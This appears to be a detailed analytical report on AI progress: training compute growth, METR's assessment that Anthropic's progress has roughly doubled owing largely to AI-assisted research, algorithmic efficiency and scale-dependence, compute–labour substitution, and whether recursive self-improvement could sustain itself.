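| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

Scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) takes little additional compute at first, but a great deal as RL approaches the scale of pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Epoch AI estimated the ratio at about 10% for o3 and between 10% and 100% for Grok 4.

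Once RL makes up a large, constant share of training compute, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total. If the total grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in RL compute takes about 17 months, whereas OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. Better RL methods, new tasks and stronger pretrained models could compensate for the slower growth in compute.

Growth in the ECI hasn't slowed so far, but the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 could be offsetting a slowdown in the gains from RL.

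## What do developers' internal data show about progress in 2026?

After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. OpenAI credits its 2026 gains mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, while Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. All three accounts rest on compute figures and test results that outsiders usually have to estimate, but the companies decide how much of that evidence to make public.

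### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on 5 November and drew on work between 12 August and 29 October. METR asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, and historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR also saw headcounts, code output, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, according to the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). METR is funded by donations and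 takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

### How much faster did the models improve?

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR compares the past year's benchmark progress with everything Anthropic achieved between October 2023 and October 2025.

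The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had scores for three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. From the released models alone, a sceptic could see one large jump at Claude Mythos and little change in pace before or after it. The newer models continued the steeper trend.

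| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9× (1.5–2.8) |
| Toby Ord, treating Mythos as a one-time jump | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (plausibly 1.3–3) |

METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a roughly twofold speed-up, according to Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The result of such a fit can depend heavily on when the faster period is assumed to begin. When Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview in April, it found a 1.9-fold speed-up if that period began with Claude Opus 4.5, but a 4.3-fold speed-up if it began with Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos. When the faster period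 is that short, a single strong model determines the slope.

Ord gets his lower figure by reading the same scores differently. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that large runs tend to bring a one-time jump. Once he allows for that jump, the remaining scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. METR adds that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

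Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, the doubling overstates how much the industry's frontier accelerated.

Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, and METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section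 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its threshold, Rodriguez reports.

### Why faster compute growth was not the cause

METR says it is "confident" that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR could compare Anthropic's actual compute before and after October 2025, but outsiders cannot because the figures are not public.

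A rough calculation still makes the conclusion plausible. Capability scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so if compute grows by the same factor every year, however large, scores rise by about the same number of points each year. For progress to speed up, that factor has to increase.

Suppose Anthropic's compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and accounted for 46% of its earlier progress, the share implied by Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Compute's contribution would have to roughly triple to raise the rate of progress 1.9-fold on its own, which would require compute to grow about 85-fold a year. Even if compute had accounted for all of the earlier progress, it would have had to grow about 17-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. An unusually large training run could explain one unusually good model, as Ord suggests for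 Mythos, but it could hardly explain a year of faster progress across many models.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

METR's best guess is that Anthropic's own use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It reached this estimate partly by elimination. METR thinks other causes, which could include a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough, probably played a large part in starting the acceleration in late 2025, but it doubts that they explain why the faster pace has lasted.

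The timing also fits, since scores began to rise faster around the time that Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that the models had sped up their work considerably, and one said promising discoveries came about because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR heard that AI helps mainly as an assistant, with early signs of more independent contributions. Most of the remaining reasoning is secret, and METR is very uncertain about the number.

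Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly disclose how much of their R&D AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is divided. Using Slack messages and other work records, Anthropic rated its own R&D on a six-level scale designed by Epoch AI. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share was less than 1% in February. AI either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work in August, but worked fully autonomously in none of the areas Anthropic measured.

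AI-led research can explain little of the initial speedup in these figures, because progress sped up in October 2025 and Claude was still leading almost none of the work four months later. Any help from AI in that early period must have come from assistance with coding and experiments. This is consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. If AI is now the main cause of the faster progress, it became so during 2026.

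Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher than METR's estimate for the company. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up a researcher doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

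Code output is easier to count but also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one, since AI can easily produce long-winded code.

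Even when researchers really do work faster, AI progress speeds up by less. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written when AI's help was smaller, estimated that engineers working 1.6 times as fast would speed up AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. Engineering is only part of a research team's work, the team also needs compute for experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of progress. A twelvefold gain reported by individuals is therefore compatible with a doubling for the company but doesn't confirm it.

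### A cause of acceleration can be a smaller part of progress

The 80% is a share of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, not of its total progress. If its models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 19, AI's help would account for 80% of the extra 9 points. That is 7.2 points, or 38% of the current rate.

Training compute can have caused none of the acceleration and still matter a great deal. If it supplied 4.6 of the original 10 points and continues to supply the same amount, the current rate breaks down as follows:

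| Source | Points a year before | Points a year now | Share of current progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4.6 | 4.6 | 24% |
| AI's additional help | – | 7.2 | 38% |
| Human research, data and other causes | 5.4 | 7.2 | 38% |

The compute share in this example comes from public data on other developers' models, and Anthropic's share could be quite different. But if Anthropic's compute stopped growing, it would lose those 4.6 points, even though compute had nothing to do with the recent speed-up. It might lose more, because the AI that helps its researchers also uses compute. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

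### Objections to the assessment

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its team disagreed on some points.

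Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. His agreement gives those conclusions some support because he has seen the evidence, though he has also been responsible for deciding what others may see.

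METR cautions that AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster than it was. But the index can also miss important gains. METR notes that AI's scores on maths benchmarks have not accelerated much, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", and nobody has shown a similar doubling for work that is hard to grade.

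Growth in total compute spending is harder to rule out as an explanation. METR's published finding concerns training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments, and Anthropic had much more money to spend on them. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. According to Epoch AI, rising revenue and investment have let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown. If Anthropic's budget for experiments also started growing faster in late 2025, its researchers would have found better algorithms sooner even without AI's help.

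METR examined compute for experiments when it looked for bottlenecks, and found no sign that a shortage of algorithms, data or either kind of compute would stop progress in the next twelve months, though its view changed several times and it is not confident. But we would also expect compute for experiments to be plentiful if it were driving the acceleration. METR's 80% leaves about a fifth for all other causes, and outsiders can't tell whether that is enough without the redacted figures.

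### Anthropic's training compute and the legal thresholds

In a broader account of Anthropic's progress, Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to both Kaplan and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan wrote that these included some models that advanced the frontier. If GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27 FLOP, as the New York Times estimated, Anthropic sometimes reached the frontier with roughly a tenth of a close competitor's compute.

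His statement helps to explain why internal data and public studies disagree. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, their estimate of its growth is still correct. But if they overestimate newer models' compute by a larger factor, they attribute too much of the progress to compute. Suppose a developer's effective compute grows 30-fold while its training compute grows threefold. Training compute then accounts for 32% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, but an outsider who believes it grew tenfold will put its share at 68%. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't establish that outsiders' errors grew over time, but it makes this more likely, because estimates that assumed the old trend would become less accurate each year that Anthropic's compute grew more slowly than that.

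Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That description fits a company whose experiments use far more compute than its final training runs. Whether algorithmic progress could continue without that compute is a separate question.

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need oversight. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two such rules. The EU AI Act places additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework, since withdrawn, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the most capable in the world, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP and would have fallen below the US threshold. They may well exceed the EU threshold, since they could still have used several times 10^25 FLOP.

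Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less effective over time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, which is below both thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators use compute only as a first filter for models that deserve closer examination, update the thresholds, and add other measures. Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for that recommendation. Regulators can still use compute to identify some models before training ends, when no test results exist, but they can't assume that a model below the thresholds is harmless.

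### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's explanations

OpenAI gives AI a smaller role in its explanation than METR does. In the essay where it published its loss figures, the company attributes the steep fall in pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, "and only in a smaller part to automation". It also reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics.

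OpenAI's account explains a fall in pretraining loss, while METR's explains a rise in benchmark scores, which also reflect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of research and compute, so its statement doesn't show how much each contributed. Larger training runs could still be a major cause of the fall in loss, whereas METR rules them out as a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration. The two companies may have made progress in different ways, since GPT-6 Astra apparently used far more compute than most Claude models.

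Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

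In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI can account for much of a company's progress without speeding it up, for example if it takes over work that people used to do or makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. Google DeepMind's newest models may also have benefited more from self-improvement than those in the October data. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the only trend Google DeepMind has reported is steady.

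## Do better algorithms themselves depend on more compute?

Better algorithms depend on compute to a large extent, in two ways. First, some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so developers who can't do large runs get little benefit from them. Second, researchers need compute to run the experiments that find and test new methods. The evidence for the first is fairly strong for pretraining up to 2023 but thin for later methods. The second is harder to measure, and researchers disagree about whether large numbers of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experimental compute.

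### Methods that pay off at scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the individual improvements behind that number. They started with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss.

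On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most improvements were small. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A newer optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter updates) gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a better way of representing token order gave a 1.44-fold gain. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

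The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language models before the Transformer. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

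Most of the missing gain appears only in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design:

L − E = A × C^(−α)

The left side is the reducible loss, and C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for a Transformer built to an early recipe. Ten times the compute therefore removes 14% of an LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of the Transformer's. To keep up with a Transformer that gets ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.089/0.067), or about 21 times as much. The Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in its compute, as the fitted curves show:

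| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14× |
| 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 130× |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300× |

The Chinchilla correction, which rebalanced model size and data, also matters more in larger runs. At the small scale that Kaplan and colleagues studied, their advice was nearly right. A formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived puts the gain from the correction at about 1.2-fold for a run of 10^20 FLOP and 3.7-fold for one of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, their reconstruction of the whole gain since 2012 looks like this:

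| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Move from LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with the same benefit at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two rows multiply to about 1,300. This matches the gain for 10^22 FLOP in the earlier table because the experiments used models with a good balance of size and data. The total comes from a revised version of the paper. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 6,930-fold gain. In both versions, scale-dependent changes account for close to 90% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

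The halving of the total shows how uncertain the extrapolation is. The largest Transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule, so the 2023 figure extends the curves to about 65,000 times that compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

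The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's formula closely, and some didn't. For a run with Gopher's compute, the formula gives about 115 billion training tokens, but DeepMind used 300 billion. With the original Chinchilla constants, the correction would cut the compute needed by a factor of 13 for a model that followed the formula, but only by a factor of about 4 for Gopher. The refitted constants lower Gopher's factor to about 2.

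Still, experiments directly showed a steeper curve for Transformers, and the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the reconstructed gain in all the sensitivity tests. The conclusion that scale-dependent changes dominated is therefore better supported than any of the totals.

The experiments did not test better training data, which can help small models a great deal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. If cheaper hardware explains a factor of six, about a hundredfold gain remains. The essay's rough guess is that better data contributed a factor of 8, better learning algorithms 5 and engineering optimisations 2.5. Its author has no experience of training language models, but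 the hundredfold total shows that developers can make large gains without scaling up. Gundlach and colleagues' finding of slow progress in small models covers only network design and training methods.

### How scale-dependence changes the split

When a method works better at scale, part of the gain comes from combining it with more compute. Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10^19 FLOP to a Transformer trained with 10^22. The extra compute alone would multiply effective compute by 1,000, and the Transformer alone would multiply it by 130. Together they would multiply it by 1.3 million, ten times the product of the separate gains.

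On a logarithmic scale, compute alone accounts for 49% of the growth and the Transformer alone for 35%. The other 16% appears only when the developer has both. The usual calculation counts this joint part as algorithmic, which raises the algorithms' share to 51%. Counting it as compute would raise compute's share to 65%. Neither choice is wrong, but a forecaster asking what would happen if compute stopped growing should use the second, because the joint gain would stop too.

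A one-time invention can also look like continuing progress. If a developer keeps the same Transformer design but raises compute from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, the design's efficiency relative to LSTMs grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout.

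Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses earlier figures from the same work to estimate how much algorithmic efficiency would have improved if compute had not grown. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but only 155-fold in runs held at 10^18 FLOP. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the gain came from the single move to Transformers.

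These results can't explain the faster efficiency gains estimated for recent years. The Rosetta Stone study covers 2023–2025, when nearly all leading models were already Transformers and developers knew about the Chinchilla correction. If recent progress also depends on scale, that dependence must come from other methods.

Mixture-of-experts designs may save more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that these designs save a factor of two at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies that found that the gain grows with compute. The studies disagree widely about its size: one found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The benefit of reinforcement learning (RL) probably depends on scale as well, since small models succeed less often at first and stop improving at lower scores, but nobody has measured how it changes with total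 training compute. By contrast, one study suggests that filtering training data helps small runs and hurts sufficiently large ones.

Past progress at a fixed scale may also understate what researchers could achieve if they were limited to that scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that companies expected their compute to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that suit large runs. Under a lasting limit on compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that make small runs efficient, as academic researchers already do.

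### How much compute does it take to find a better method?

Many useful methods began with experiments that used modest amounts of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware from the original paper. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips.

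Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because they perform mathematically equivalent calculations more efficiently, so testing them doesn't require a full training run. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100s.

Barnett also estimated that if a government had capped experiments at the total compute used to train GPT-2, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. A cap of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

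The count weights every innovation equally, though a few methods produced most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The Transformer would have fit within both caps, but the Chinchilla correction might not have, because finding it took hundreds of training runs and it barely helps in small ones. Under a strict cap, researchers could discover a method without recognising its value.

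Published papers also leave out most failed experiments, and later tests at larger scale often use more compute than the original work. Barnett covered only pretraining methods that open developers disclosed. However, the researchers in his sample had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, so some could probably have reached the same result with less.

Among algorithmic innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the compute used for experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median innovation of this kind will need about 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A compute cap that would have blocked half of past innovations would then block many more.

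### Can more researchers replace experimental compute?

AI systems can already do some research work, and a company could run many copies of them. Whether these copies would speed up progress without more chips for experiments depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists describe the relationship with a production function, a formula that converts inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this one:

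research effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. Researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully and learning more from small ones. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have more ideas than they have compute to test. At exactly 1, the formula simplifies to K^γ × L^(1−γ).

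Suppose a company gets ten times the research labour while its experimental compute stays fixed. The table sets both inputs to 1 at the start and gives compute a weight of 0.45, from a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that Kwa cites.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10× labour | Effort with 100× labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 5.1× | 41× | None |
| 1 | 3.5× | 13× | None |
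| 0.5 (complements) | 2.0× | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× | 1× | 1× |

When the inputs are complements, almost all the possible benefit comes from the first tenfold increase. Even at an elasticity of 1, the company would need to make its researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double its research effort. By the same formula, tripling experimental compute raises research effort about 1.6-fold with no extra labour.

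AI labour also requires compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running AI systems that do research and running their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by greatly increasing compute per employee, compute and labour are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that they are.

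An alternative version of the estimate counts experiments near the scale of the frontier instead of raw compute. Companies that train larger models also need larger experiments, so each experiment became more expensive even as computation became cheaper. In this version, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

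The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. That assumption holds constant the number of frontier-scale experiments, one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. Epoch AI's later breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests that research used several times as much compute as final training runs. The staff figures also include people who don't do research.

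Evidence on individual methods doesn't settle the question. If the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only in large runs, researchers need frontier-scale experiments, which favours the complements version. Barnett's catalogue gives some support to the substitutes version, because about half of the innovations in it needed little compute. Scaling laws also support it, because they reduce the need for large experiments.

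Whether compute and research labor are substitutes or complements strongly affects whether AI research could take off on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × (research effort)^λ. A is the quality of current algorithms, φ measures how past improvements affect the search for new ones, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. With substitutes, explosive growth requires φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. With complements, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort, so explosive growth requires φ > 1. They consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then already have produced an explosion.

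People can also be a bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model, AI can perform only a share α of research tasks. Even with unlimited compute, research capacity can't exceed the human workforce multiplied by 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ, now a measure of how well one research task can replace another, is below 1. This limit depends heavily on the last few tasks that need people. If σ is 0.5, automating half of the tasks can raise capacity at most fourfold, and automating 90% at most 100-fold.

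### Could AI research sustain its own acceleration?

In a self-sustaining loop, AI improves algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and progress keeps speeding up without more compute or more human researchers. Automating research doesn't guarantee such a loop, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the strength of the loop in three steps:

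1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 0.065 points.
2. Each additional ECI point raises research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.
3. A 1% increase in research effort eventually produces about 1% more efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year.

The loop sustains itself if a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1% after one cycle. For that to happen, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%.

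Both numbers depend on uncertain assumptions. The 15% threshold assumes that efficiency triples each year. If it grows sixfold while research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 9%, and the loop would be almost strong enough to meet it. But the estimated effect of 9% per ECI point is probably too high, because people tend to exaggerate their own gains and labour is only one input to research. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per ECI point. However, the effect per point seems to be growing, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

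A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If every 1% gain leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, the gains total 2.5%. In this model, efficiency would grow about 2.5 times as fast in the long run as it would without AI's help, but growth would still depend on adding people and compute. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself.

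Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. On the scale used above, that would put its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, and the loop would speed up long-run progress by only 11% to 25%. He expects AI to improve very quickly and to become superhuman in areas where computers can check the answers, but he sees no evidence of a sudden explosion.

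Much of Naam's case rests on OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on three-hour tasks in METR's benchmark. Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times as hard as benchmarks suggest, and that AI is far from completing the weeks-long projects that independent research requires.

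He acknowledges that the tasks are not directly comparable. The records also measure independence better than usefulness. A model that needs correction every 15 minutes can make a researcher much faster even though it can't run a laboratory.

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued that research has diminishing returns, that faster progress requires exponentially more compute and money, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's November assessment has since weakened the claim about acceleration, at least for Anthropic. The diminishing-returns argument has more support. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

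Small experiments with AI agents show diminishing returns to spending. METR had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found some improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, for roughly $2,500 per 1% speedup. The published curve of the agent's progress comes from a single run, and better models may get further before they stall.

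The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for a strong feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, an argument Noahpinion also reports. He compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. In both fields, he argues, persistence and the ability to combine ideas from neighbouring areas are useful, and computers can check results. Patel estimates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and around the clock, could do about 50 times as much each week. It could also build far more of the training tasks that RL needs.

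Patel's comparison is strongest for work such as making code run faster, where a test takes seconds. It is weaker for new network designs, because testing a training method may take a large run, whereas checking a proof takes little compute. Improvements to code are also limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI could therefore produce a burst of progress that slows once the remaining problems require experiments that need a lot of compute.

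The length of each cycle also limits how fast a loop can run. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinitely fast in finite time only if the length of each cycle rapidly approaches zero. If every generation of AI still requires months of training, progress could accelerate for years without becoming infinitely fast.

All of these calculations hold compute fixed, but companies with better models also earn more and can buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this as a separate loop, in which higher revenue pays for larger training runs and more experiments. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone, for as long as companies can get the money, chips and electricity.

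## How far can training compute grow by 2030?

A training run of about 10^29 FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest so far, looks physically possible by 2030. There will probably be enough electricity and chips, and the chips should be able to communicate fast enough. Money is the tighter limit, because growth at the recent pace would eventually require a single developer to earn trillions of dollars a year. If spending grows much more slowly, the largest run in 2030 may use closer to 10^28 FLOP.

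### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

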